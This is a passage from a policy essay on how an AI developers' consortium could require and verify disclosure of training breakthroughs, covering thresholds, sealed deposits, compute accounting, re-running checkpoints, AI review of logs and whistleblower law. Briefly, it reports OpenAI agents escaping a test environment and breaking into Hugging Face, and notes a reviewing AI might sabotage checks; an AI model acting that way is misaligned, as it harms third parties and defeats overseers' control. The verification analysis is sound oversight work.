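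The event that triggers the duty to disclose should be something the consortium can measure. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can estimate the size of a run before starting it, so these limits are fairly easy to apply. But like MAGIC's threshold, they don't account for more efficient algorithms, so Scher and colleagues propose separate restrictions on algorithm research.

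A sharing agreement could measure how much compute a method saves. If the standard method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach a given score and a new one needs 7 × 10²², the saving is 30%. Suppose members must report any method that saves at least 20%. A member could keep secret five methods that each save 10%, even though together they would save about 41% if their effects multiplied. The agreement should therefore count unreported methods together. Two of these methods would save 19%, but a third would raise the saving to 27%, and the member would have to report all three.

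Some important results don't save compute, so the clause also needs a list of capabilities that members must report when a model first shows them. For both triggers, the deadline should run from a date that an inspector can find in the member's records. Members can send a short notice first and a full report later. The duty also has to continue after a member leaves, or a company could resign to avoid reporting a valuable result.

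The clause should name a single recipient for disclosures. Qualcomm pointed out that it had disclosed the technology behind its patents to a different standards project, and that the person who reviewed that disclosure later chaired the Joint Video Team. The court didn't accept this as a substitute for telling the team. A registrar who issues dated receipts would prevent such arguments.

### A sample clause and a difficult case

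A clause with these parts might read as follows, with numbers that the members would have to negotiate:

1. A member must report any training method, model design or data method that matches the reference method's score with at least 20% less compute, averaged over three runs. It must count together all unreported methods that it can use in the same model.
2. A member must report any model that crosses a threshold on the capability list, and any safety finding on the safety list.
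3. The duty begins on the day the member's records first show such a result.
4. The member must send the registrar a notice within 14 days. Within 60 days, and before using the result in a product, it must send a report that would let a competent team reproduce the result. The registrar must pass the report to all members.
5. A member that discovers a significant error or omission in a report must correct it within 14 days.
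6. Every quarter, a named research officer must ask the head of each research team about unreported results and certify to the registrar that there are none, or list them.
7. A member that leaves must still report any result that its records show before its departure.

Suppose a member finds a training trick that works better in larger runs. It saves 3% of the compute at 10²¹ FLOP, 8% at 10²² and 13% at 10²³. If the saving keeps growing by five percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, it will reach 23% in the 10²⁵ FLOP run the member is planning. No test has shown a 20% saving, so the member has no duty to report the trick yet.

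The duty might not begin after the large run either. The clause requires an average over three runs, and a developer is unlikely to repeat its most expensive run twice to measure one trick. The consortium could fix this by publishing a reference curve that shows the score the reference method should reach with each amount of compute. If the member's 10²⁵ FLOP model matches the curve's score for 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the saving is about 23%, and the member would have to report the trick after a single run.

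By then, the member may have had a secret lead for months. The consortium could add an earlier trigger for any method whose tests at three or more sizes predict a 20% saving in a planned run. But such predictions are often wrong, so members would receive many reports of tricks that stopped working at larger sizes. They would also have to disclose each of their own promising ideas before knowing whether it worked.

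A reasonable compromise is for a prediction to trigger only a sealed notice, which the registrar doesn't pass on. The full report would be due 60 days after the large run ends or nine months after the notice, whichever comes first. A member could try to avoid the early trigger by testing at only two sizes, but it would then risk an expensive run on weaker evidence, and the result of that run would still trigger the duty to report.

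### When a member may hold back

Members sometimes have good reasons not to share a result with everyone, but a broad exception could make the disclosure rule ineffective. Almost any improvement in training makes dangerous models cheaper to build, so a member could call its most profitable methods too dangerous to share. An exception should therefore affect only who receives the details and when, and the member should still have to report that the result exists.

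| Reason | Who sees the details first | What other members receive | When the exception ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous finding | A small panel with security clearance, and the government if necessary | The general type of finding and any precautions | When the panel decides, with a review every 90 days |
| Security flaw | Whoever can repair it, and the panel | Any precautions they need | After the repair, or after 90 days unless the panel extends it |
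| Another company's secret | The panel sees the contract but not the secret | The member's own contribution | When the owner agrees or the contract allows it |
| Unconfirmed result | Nobody, unless the panel opens the sealed notice | The number of sealed notices | On confirmation, or after nine months |

A member could also abuse the exception for third-party secrets by signing contracts that forbid disclosure. The clause should bar new contracts that would stop a member from reporting its own research.

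AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography show how staged disclosure can work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The main result was a quantum algorithm that in theory weakens two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats known attacks only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses, according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication.

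The government has described other findings only vaguely. On 2 December three US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but they didn't name the systems (The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026)). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing but couldn't yet share all the details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

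When asked what was affected, Prince said people should assume it was anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older methods in wide use (Hindustan Times, *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*). The White House repeated on 3 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (CNA).

These discoveries probably go beyond Anthropic's published papers, which concern the standards the government wants everyone to adopt. Some of the people who could act on the findings learned about them early, while the public received a precaution without the details. This resembles the exception for dangerous findings, but outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy is justified. A consortium's panel could check this if it saw the details.

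The panel would also need to review its decisions, because a finding that is safe to share now might later help an attacker. Mint's *Anthropic's AI research rattles encryption debate* reports that IBM, which helped develop the two standards, warned that improvements to Anthropic's method could lead to more effective attacks.

A different problem is that a company can share a model's results without sharing how it got them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians can use a correct proof without access to the model, but a rival developer would probably care more about how OpenAI trained the model.

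Under the sample clause, publishing the manuscripts wouldn't be enough if the model had crossed a threshold on the capability list or relied on a reportable training method. The 14 days would start from the model's first qualifying result, which may have come well before publication. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A consortium could allow extra time to check those results while requiring prompt notice about the model.

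### Sealed deposit

A sealed deposit lets a member prove that it had a result by a certain date without revealing the result. Robert Hooke used a simple version in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram. Two years later he revealed the Latin sentence it spelled, and readers could check that the letters matched, which showed that he had known the law in 1676.

The modern version uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a fingerprint 64 characters long. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A fingerprint published or deposited as a record of a file's exact contents is called a commitment.

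A member writes its report, adds a long random number to the file and calculates the file's fingerprint. It gives the sealed file to a neutral holder and the fingerprint to the registrar, who records the date. When the holder later opens the file, anyone with a copy can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches the registrar's record, which confirms that nobody has changed the file. Without the random number, a rival might be able to guess the contents. For example, if the file contained only a whole-number benchmark score from 0 to 100, the rival could calculate the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

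The holder needs the file itself rather than just its fingerprint, because a member could later refuse to produce the file or claim to have lost it. Members who don't trust the holder to keep the file secret could encrypt it and split the key among five trustees, so that any three could open it together. A member might still deposit a meaningless file, so inspectors bound by secrecy should open a random sample of the deposits.

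The registrar's dated receipts also need protection, because many digital receipts rely on signatures that use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which Prince advised people to treat as affected. The registrar could avoid relying on these signatures by publishing each day's fingerprints in several places where nobody can quietly edit them later.

Sealed deposits also benefit honest members. If a rival reports the same method first, a member can prove that it had already found the method and didn't copy it. If another member accuses it of delay, the deposit shows that it had the result by the date of the deposit, though it could have had it earlier. The fingerprint doesn't show that the report is true.

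A member could also deposit ten conflicting predictions and later open only the correct one. The registrar should therefore number every deposit and require members to open all of them eventually. Even then, a member who wants to hide a method could choose never to deposit it.

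## Detecting withheld results from compute, records and behaviour

If a member neither reports nor deposits a method, the registrar has nothing to check, so the consortium has to look for other signs of withheld results. Chips and power use can reveal a large training run, but the idea that reduced the compute it needed might fit on a single page. Outsiders can often tell that a member trained a model without learning how.

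Researchers still need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half needed no more than the capacity of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and about half needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took a negligible number of operations to test because they did the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers could confirm that they worked without training a whole model.

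A cluster of eight H100s is nearly impossible to detect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities, but about half of these innovations could still be developed outside them. Barnett's figures come from published papers, so they omit failed experiments, many later tests at larger scale, and anything that closed developers did not publish. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

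Large improvements may be harder to confirm in secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older model design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both depend on scale. A member could think of such an idea in private but would need big runs to confirm it and bigger ones to benefit from it. The consortium's best chance of detecting a withheld idea of this kind is therefore to know about every large run and examine what went into it.

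### From banned research to undisclosed research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) has the broadest list of detection methods, though it deals with a different problem, how governments could enforce a ban on research that might lead to superintelligence. Scher dropped the least promising mechanisms from a larger set and sorted the remaining 28 by what they target. He ranked them only within each group, informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the work needed to develop them. Five of the 28, such as public statements by world leaders, aren't verification in the usual sense.

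A consortium could use a mechanism from this list if the mechanism works with members' consent, without police or spies, and could expose an unreported result. The last two columns of the table show whether each mechanism meets these two conditions.

| Group | Number | Ranked first by Scher | Useful to a consortium | Of little use to a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Whistleblowers, interviews | Sting operations, lie detectors, intelligence gathering |
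| Declared organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Code review, resident auditors, signed attestations, registered research plans, recordkeeping, tests for unexplained gains | Monitoring of chip design and chip factories |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for novel methods | Review of training runs and training data, monitoring of chips for experiments | Restricting chips to approved models |
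| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research | None | All three |

Under a ban, doing the forbidden research is the violation. Consortium members do the same kind of research every day, so an inspector has to tell reported methods from unreported ones. But the inspector knows who the members are, and they have agreed to inspections. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a ban, but a consortium would face that problem only if a member went as far as hiding one.

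The review of training runs adapts especially well to a consortium. Scher wants inspectors to read the code for large runs and look for new methods, because a group that made a discovery in a small secret facility would still want to use a large monitored cluster to exploit it. A consortium's inspector could do the same and check each method against the registrar's files. Any method missing from the files would need an explanation.

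Some of the cheaper mechanisms would strengthen the quarterly certificate in the sample clause. Scher suggests signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions, although he expects these to fail against a highly competent adversary. He also suggests that organisations register research plans in advance. In a consortium, the inspector could then ask about any registered project that never produced a report.

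### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking of AI use into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened, that it met the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

They propose six largely independent layers of evidence for these tasks. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do, network taps could record data passing between them, and analogue sensors such as power meters could measure their activity. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a member would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

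A private consortium has no intelligence agency, so it can use only the other five layers. The two that rely on employees could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. These technical tools were still immature in 2026, when the think tank IFP recommended that the US government and industry build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

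Network taps still need much engineering work. Baker and colleagues calculate that the data from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to take samples or process the data immediately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a dated hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, much like the commitment in a sealed deposit. If a checker later asked, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic.

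All six layers are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so they could expose a hidden flagship model far more easily than a hidden experiment.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a member's chips could have done with the work the member declares. The checker starts with an inventory of the chips and uses electricity meters to find how many hours they were active. Multiplying those hours by the chips' top speed gives the most work they could have done. Real workloads never reach that maximum, so the checker also needs the utilisation, the share of top speed the chips achieved. Finally, the checker subtracts the declared runs.

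Suppose a member has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about that of an H100. They run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the member's declared runs add up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the total, is unexplained. That would be enough to train a substantial model in secret, but the gap could also have an innocent explanation.

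The inventory might be wrong, for example because the member rented some of its chips to another company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who uses which chips, notes that SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Members must therefore declare the chips they rent from others as well as those they rent out. When both companies belong to the consortium, the checker can compare their declarations. The checker can also compare the inventory with the member's power supply, as Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's compute from the data-centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed.

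The member might also have declared only the runs that produced its finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A member that left out this work would have a large gap in its accounts, so the consortium should require a complete list of jobs, including experiments and the compute used to serve customers. To hide an experiment, a member would then have to label it falsely, which an inspector might notice in the records.

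Utilisation causes the most trouble. If the chips in the example had averaged 32% utilisation instead of 40%, they would have done only about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap would disappear. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware and the work, and that there is no simple way to measure it from outside. They describe three ways to address this problem.

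A checker can estimate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken by assuming that the member did it efficiently. The 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the declared runs account for 174 million of them. A cautious checker who assumed 50% would accept only 139 million, which would add 35 million chip-hours to the unexplained total even if the member had told the truth. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the utilisation developers achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers to reach it.

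The checker can instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, so a third of the operations would look unexplained. To stop members from using repetition as an excuse for undeclared work, the consortium could limit how much of it it accepts.

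The third approach is to check whether the chips' power use over time fits the declared type of work. In training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes more power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre and looked for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a checker who acted on each one separately would get about three false alarms a day from an honest site.

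Other work with a similar rhythm also set off the detector, and the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre to test it on. If it works in practice, it could reveal that a cluster supposedly serving customers is training a model, but not that a declared training run uses an undeclared method.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail, but their false alarms add up across a large cluster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single chip and trained a detector to recognise the chip's permitted work. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but a checker would clearly need to respond only when many chips raised alarms at the same time.

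### What compute accounting misses

Suppose the member tests its new method in an experiment of 10²³ FLOP, about 0.03% of the quarter's total. The whole fleet could run it in 42 minutes, or 1,000 of the chips could run it in three days. Even if the checker could estimate total compute to within 5%, which would be very good, more than 150 such experiments would fit within the margin of error.

Important ideas have needed much less compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The fleet in the example performs that many operations in one second.

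Compute accounting can give good evidence that a member hasn't trained a large secret model, but almost no evidence that it has reported all its ideas. More accurate meters would do little to change this. To find a withheld method, an inspector needs to see the code and records for the member's declared runs.

### Training records and partial re-running

A training record, or transcript, contains everything another team would need to repeat a run. It includes the code, the settings, the data in the order it was used, and the starting point for any random choices. It also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training.

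Shavit proposed in 2023 that data centres keep such transcripts for inspectors. That same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways to detect false transcripts. Scher and Thiergart, who build on both proposals, estimated in 2024 that the method would take one to five years to develop.

A checker can test a training run without repeating all of it by choosing pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, loading the earlier one, and training it with the recorded code and data. If the record is accurate, the result should closely match the later checkpoint, though perhaps not exactly, because chips round numbers and order their calculations slightly differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore combines two tests. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the stored files since the developer recorded them, while a numerical match within a set tolerance shows that the calculation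 was correct.

Suppose a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is divided into 1,000 equal segments and the checker repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If the record is false for 100 segments, the checker has an 88% chance of picking at least one of those. If it is false for only ten, the chance falls to 18%. Repeating 20 segments takes 2% of the original compute, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about two weeks' work for 10,000 of the example's chips. The consortium could do this for a few flagship models a year, but not for every experiment.

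A match shows that the recorded code and data can produce the recorded result. Baker and colleagues add that the checker must rule out a record that someone constructed afterwards to fit a finished model. The checker can require verifiably random initial weights and data order, and can test each checkpoint for memorisation of its most recent training data, which a genuine checkpoint should show. Someone might also join records from two different runs, and a random sample would probably miss the join, so the checker needs some tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment.

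Developers can't fix a random order for the training data in advance in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, because the model generates the data during training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead. Researchers have done only limited tests of any of these safeguards.

Re-running is useful to a consortium mainly because it can confirm that the code a member discloses is the code that trained its model. Without it, a member could show inspectors an ordinary training program and use a better one in private. Once the checker has confirmed the match, an inspector can compare each part of the code with the registrar's files. If a part isn't in those files, the inspector can train small models with and without it and measure how much compute it saves. A saving of 20% or more would meet the reporting threshold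 in the sample clause. A smaller saving wouldn't rule out a reportable method, because some methods work better in larger runs.

A member could also use an unreported method to produce excellent synthetic examples, then train on them with code that looks ordinary. Baker and colleagues suggest asking developers to show where a random sample of their data came from, including the program that generated any synthetic data. The inspector could then check that program against the registrar's files too.

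These checks require access to a member's most valuable secrets, so rivals shouldn't carry them out. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat the segments and report only whether they matched. They consider building one a "tall order". Until one exists, an independent inspector could do the work on the member's own premises, under a duty of secrecy. The member would control the machines, so the inspector would have to make sure that they ran the recorded code.

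### Indirect signs

The inspector can't read every file, and needs some way to decide where to look. A member's products and behaviour sometimes provide clues.

A member may be withholding results if its model performs better than its declared compute and methods would suggest. A checker can compare the model's score with the consortium's reference curve. Suppose a member declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its model reaches the score that the curve predicts for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its reported methods halve the compute needed, they explain a score up to the level predicted for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Explaining the rest would take a further one-third reduction in the compute needed.

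An unexpectedly high score might come from undeclared compute or an unreported method, but it might also come from better data or from test questions in the training set. A better model doesn't always need more training compute. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Scher warns that researchers can't yet reliably predict how compute, data and algorithms will affect a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. He would treat an unexpected score only as a reason to investigate further.

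A sudden price cut is weaker evidence. It may mean that a member has found a cheaper way to run its models, or that it has bought better chips or is selling at a loss to win customers. Companies short of compute also have to find more efficient methods. Epoch AI cites two DeepSeek innovations, MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. DeepSeek published both. The checker should first see whether methods the member has already reported explain the lower price.

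A member that stops publishing on a subject can also arouse suspicion that it is withholding results. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb in secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency now reviews scientific literature as part of its inspections, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI research. A consortium could track how often each member publishes or files reports on each subject.

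This sign is less useful for a company that rarely publishes. A team may also stop publishing because its idea failed, its main author left, or the company found that the work was dangerous and is following the procedure for sensitive results. The checker can ask the company for the team's last few internal reports, which should show whether the work stopped or continued in private.

Staff moves may give an earlier warning. If a member takes its best researchers off several projects and puts them in a new team, it may have found something worth pursuing. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, and each member employs only a fraction of them, so tracking them is feasible. But companies often reorganise, and the new team might be replacing people who left or rushing to finish a product. Tracking individuals would also invade their privacy,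 so the consortium could ask for the size and purpose of each research team instead of names, and rely on interviews and tips for the rest.

### AI-assisted review of research logs

Researchers usually keep notes, code changes and experiment results because it is hard to work without them. No human inspector could read all of this for a large developer, but an AI system might be able to. Scher proposes that such a system screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and pass on only findings relevant to compliance. In a consortium, it could look for experiments that beat the reference method and check whether the member had reported them.

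As AI systems do more of the research, more of it will appear in logs. Their prompts and outputs pass through computers that can record them, whereas a human researcher can keep an idea in her head. Scher adds that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

The reviewing system will also produce false alarms. For example, it might flag a test in which a new method saved 25% of the compute, when the member had repeated the test twice and found savings of only 8% and 3%. The three tests average 12%, so the member had no duty to report the method. A large saving may also come from a programming error, or the method may already be in the registrar's files under another name. The system should therefore show the inspector the later tests along with the promising one.

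The inspector also has to know that the logs are complete and that the reviewing system works. Scher notes that someone might trick the system, or that the system might try to sabotage the check. The inspector can test the system by planting a few made-up breakthroughs in a copy of the logs and counting how many it finds. To look for missing logs, the inspector can compare the logs with the list of jobs from the compute accounts, since every job on a member's chips should have a matching log entry.

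It is harder to judge how much compute monitoring needs. The newsletter The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the AI work it monitored, by OpenAI's own estimate, with large differences between tasks. Reviewing stored logs could take less compute, because the inspector can check a sample and doesn't need an immediate answer.

Keeping the logs for several years would also help. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could re-examine stored programs when their tools improve. A member that expects today's reviewer to miss a hidden method would still have to worry that a later one might find it.

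### How often an alarm is right

Because every sign has innocent explanations, the consortium needs to know how often an alarm will be right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a member is hiding something in any given quarter, and that an alarm based on these signs sounds in 60% of quarters when the member is hiding something and 5% of quarters when it isn't.

Out of 1,000 member-quarters, members hide something in 50, and the alarm sounds in 30 of those. It also sounds, on average, in 47.5 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 39% of alarms are true (30 of 77.5). If a panel punished members on the alarm alone, about three in five punishments would fall on members who had hidden nothing that quarter.

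The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common withholding is. If members hide something in only 1% of quarters, that share falls to 11%, even though the alarm is no worse. A consortium that deters most breaches should therefore expect most of its alarms to be false. Reducing the rate of false alarms raises the share a great deal. If members withheld something in 5% of quarters, an alarm that sounded in only 1% of clean quarters would be right 76% of the time.

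The consortium could also wait for two separate signs. If the signs were independent and each had the original error rates, 88% of cases with both signs would involve withholding, but the consortium would catch only 36% of hidden results instead of 60%. The signs often won't be independent, because an ordinary reorganisation can both move staff and interrupt publication.

A better approach is to let one sign trigger a limited inquiry. With ten members, the original alarm would go off about three times a year, few enough for an inspector to follow up every one. The inspector could first ask for the relevant logs and an explanation, and re-run part of the recorded training only if the answer was unsatisfactory. If these inquiries proved half of the breaches that set off the alarm, the chance of proving any given breach would be 30%. The penalty would then have to be at least 3.3 times the gain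 from withholding, and higher if the consortium couldn't always collect it.

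## Employees, informants and members that report themselves

In the last example, inspectors who relied on logs and compute accounts had a 30% chance of proving a breach. An engineer who worked on the hidden method knows what her team called it, which run used it and where the results are, so a short message from her could send an inspector to the right file.

Suppose 40 employees know about a withheld method and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If half of such tips lead to proof, the overall chance of proving the breach rises from 30% to about 42%, and the minimum penalty falls from 3.3 to 2.4 times the gain.

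A member could cut the chance of a tip to about 5% by telling only five people. But a large training run needs many engineers, so a method is harder to keep secret once the member uses it. The bigger weakness in the calculation is that it assumes employees decide independently whether to report, when in fact they watch what happens to the first colleague who does.

### What keeps employees quiet

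AI developers make their staff sign confidentiality agreements and pay them partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), both of which discourage reporting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

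Equity would also discourage employees in a consortium from reporting. A secret breakthrough makes the company more valuable, so an employee who owns shares reduces her own wealth by reporting it, even if nobody finds out who she is.

She may also lose her job, or be unsure whom she is allowed to tell. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 involved both problems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

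In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine some of its records of the incident. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. Around the start of October, the company dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

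The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and METR had hired him to help read the Hugging Face logs. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

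OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

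The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that each was given a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak was told it was for the way he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang was told it was for opening an executive's email, which she says she did by mistake and reported within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

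The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled, but if its account is true, the details may be confidential. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so the remaining staff can't tell which account to believe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

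The suspected leak concerned the design of a model, a kind of result that the sample clause would require members to report. Companies guard this information even from evaluators they have invited in. Anthropic has told staff to share information with METR, but not in categories such as model architectures, where it considers the risk of leaks too high. Under the same exception, inspectors couldn't learn about many of the breakthroughs a consortium most wanted to find. The consortium's rules would have to allow employees to discuss model designs with an inspector and specify the channel for doing so. The three researchers asked OpenAI for similar clarity in their open letter, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

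### Would the law protect a report to the consortium?

Suppose an engineer in California tells the consortium's inspector that her employer is hiding a training method that uses 30% less compute. The method endangers nobody, so the whistleblower laws now in force for AI workers probably wouldn't protect her.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (LegiScan's *Bill Text*). It covers them when they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague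 with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include a private consortium or an outside evaluator such as METR.

Where SB 53 does apply, it helps employees considerably in court. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more than the fine. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

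LawAI adds that any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. A large developer violates SB 53 if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An employee who exposes a false safety claim may therefore have protection that the engineer with the harmless training method lacks.

Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). It also covers contractors, former employees and job applicants, and the employer has to show that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report, according to Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an inbox where insiders can answer follow-up questions anonymously (Help Net Security's *How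 to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). But keeping a training method from a private consortium wouldn't in itself infringe the Act.

In August 2026, Congress was considering three proposals to protect AI whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues consider Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest. It would cover reports of legal violations and warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. A nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. The third proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, has its own protections.

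| Law | What it protects | Would it cover the engineer's report? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Reports of catastrophic risk or breaches of SB 53, to listed recipients | No: wrong subject and wrong recipient |
| California's general whistleblower law (in force) | Reports of any violation of law, to the government or within the company | No, since breaking the consortium's rules isn't in itself illegal |
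| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive (in force) | Reports of infringements of the Act | No, unless the withholding also infringes the Act |
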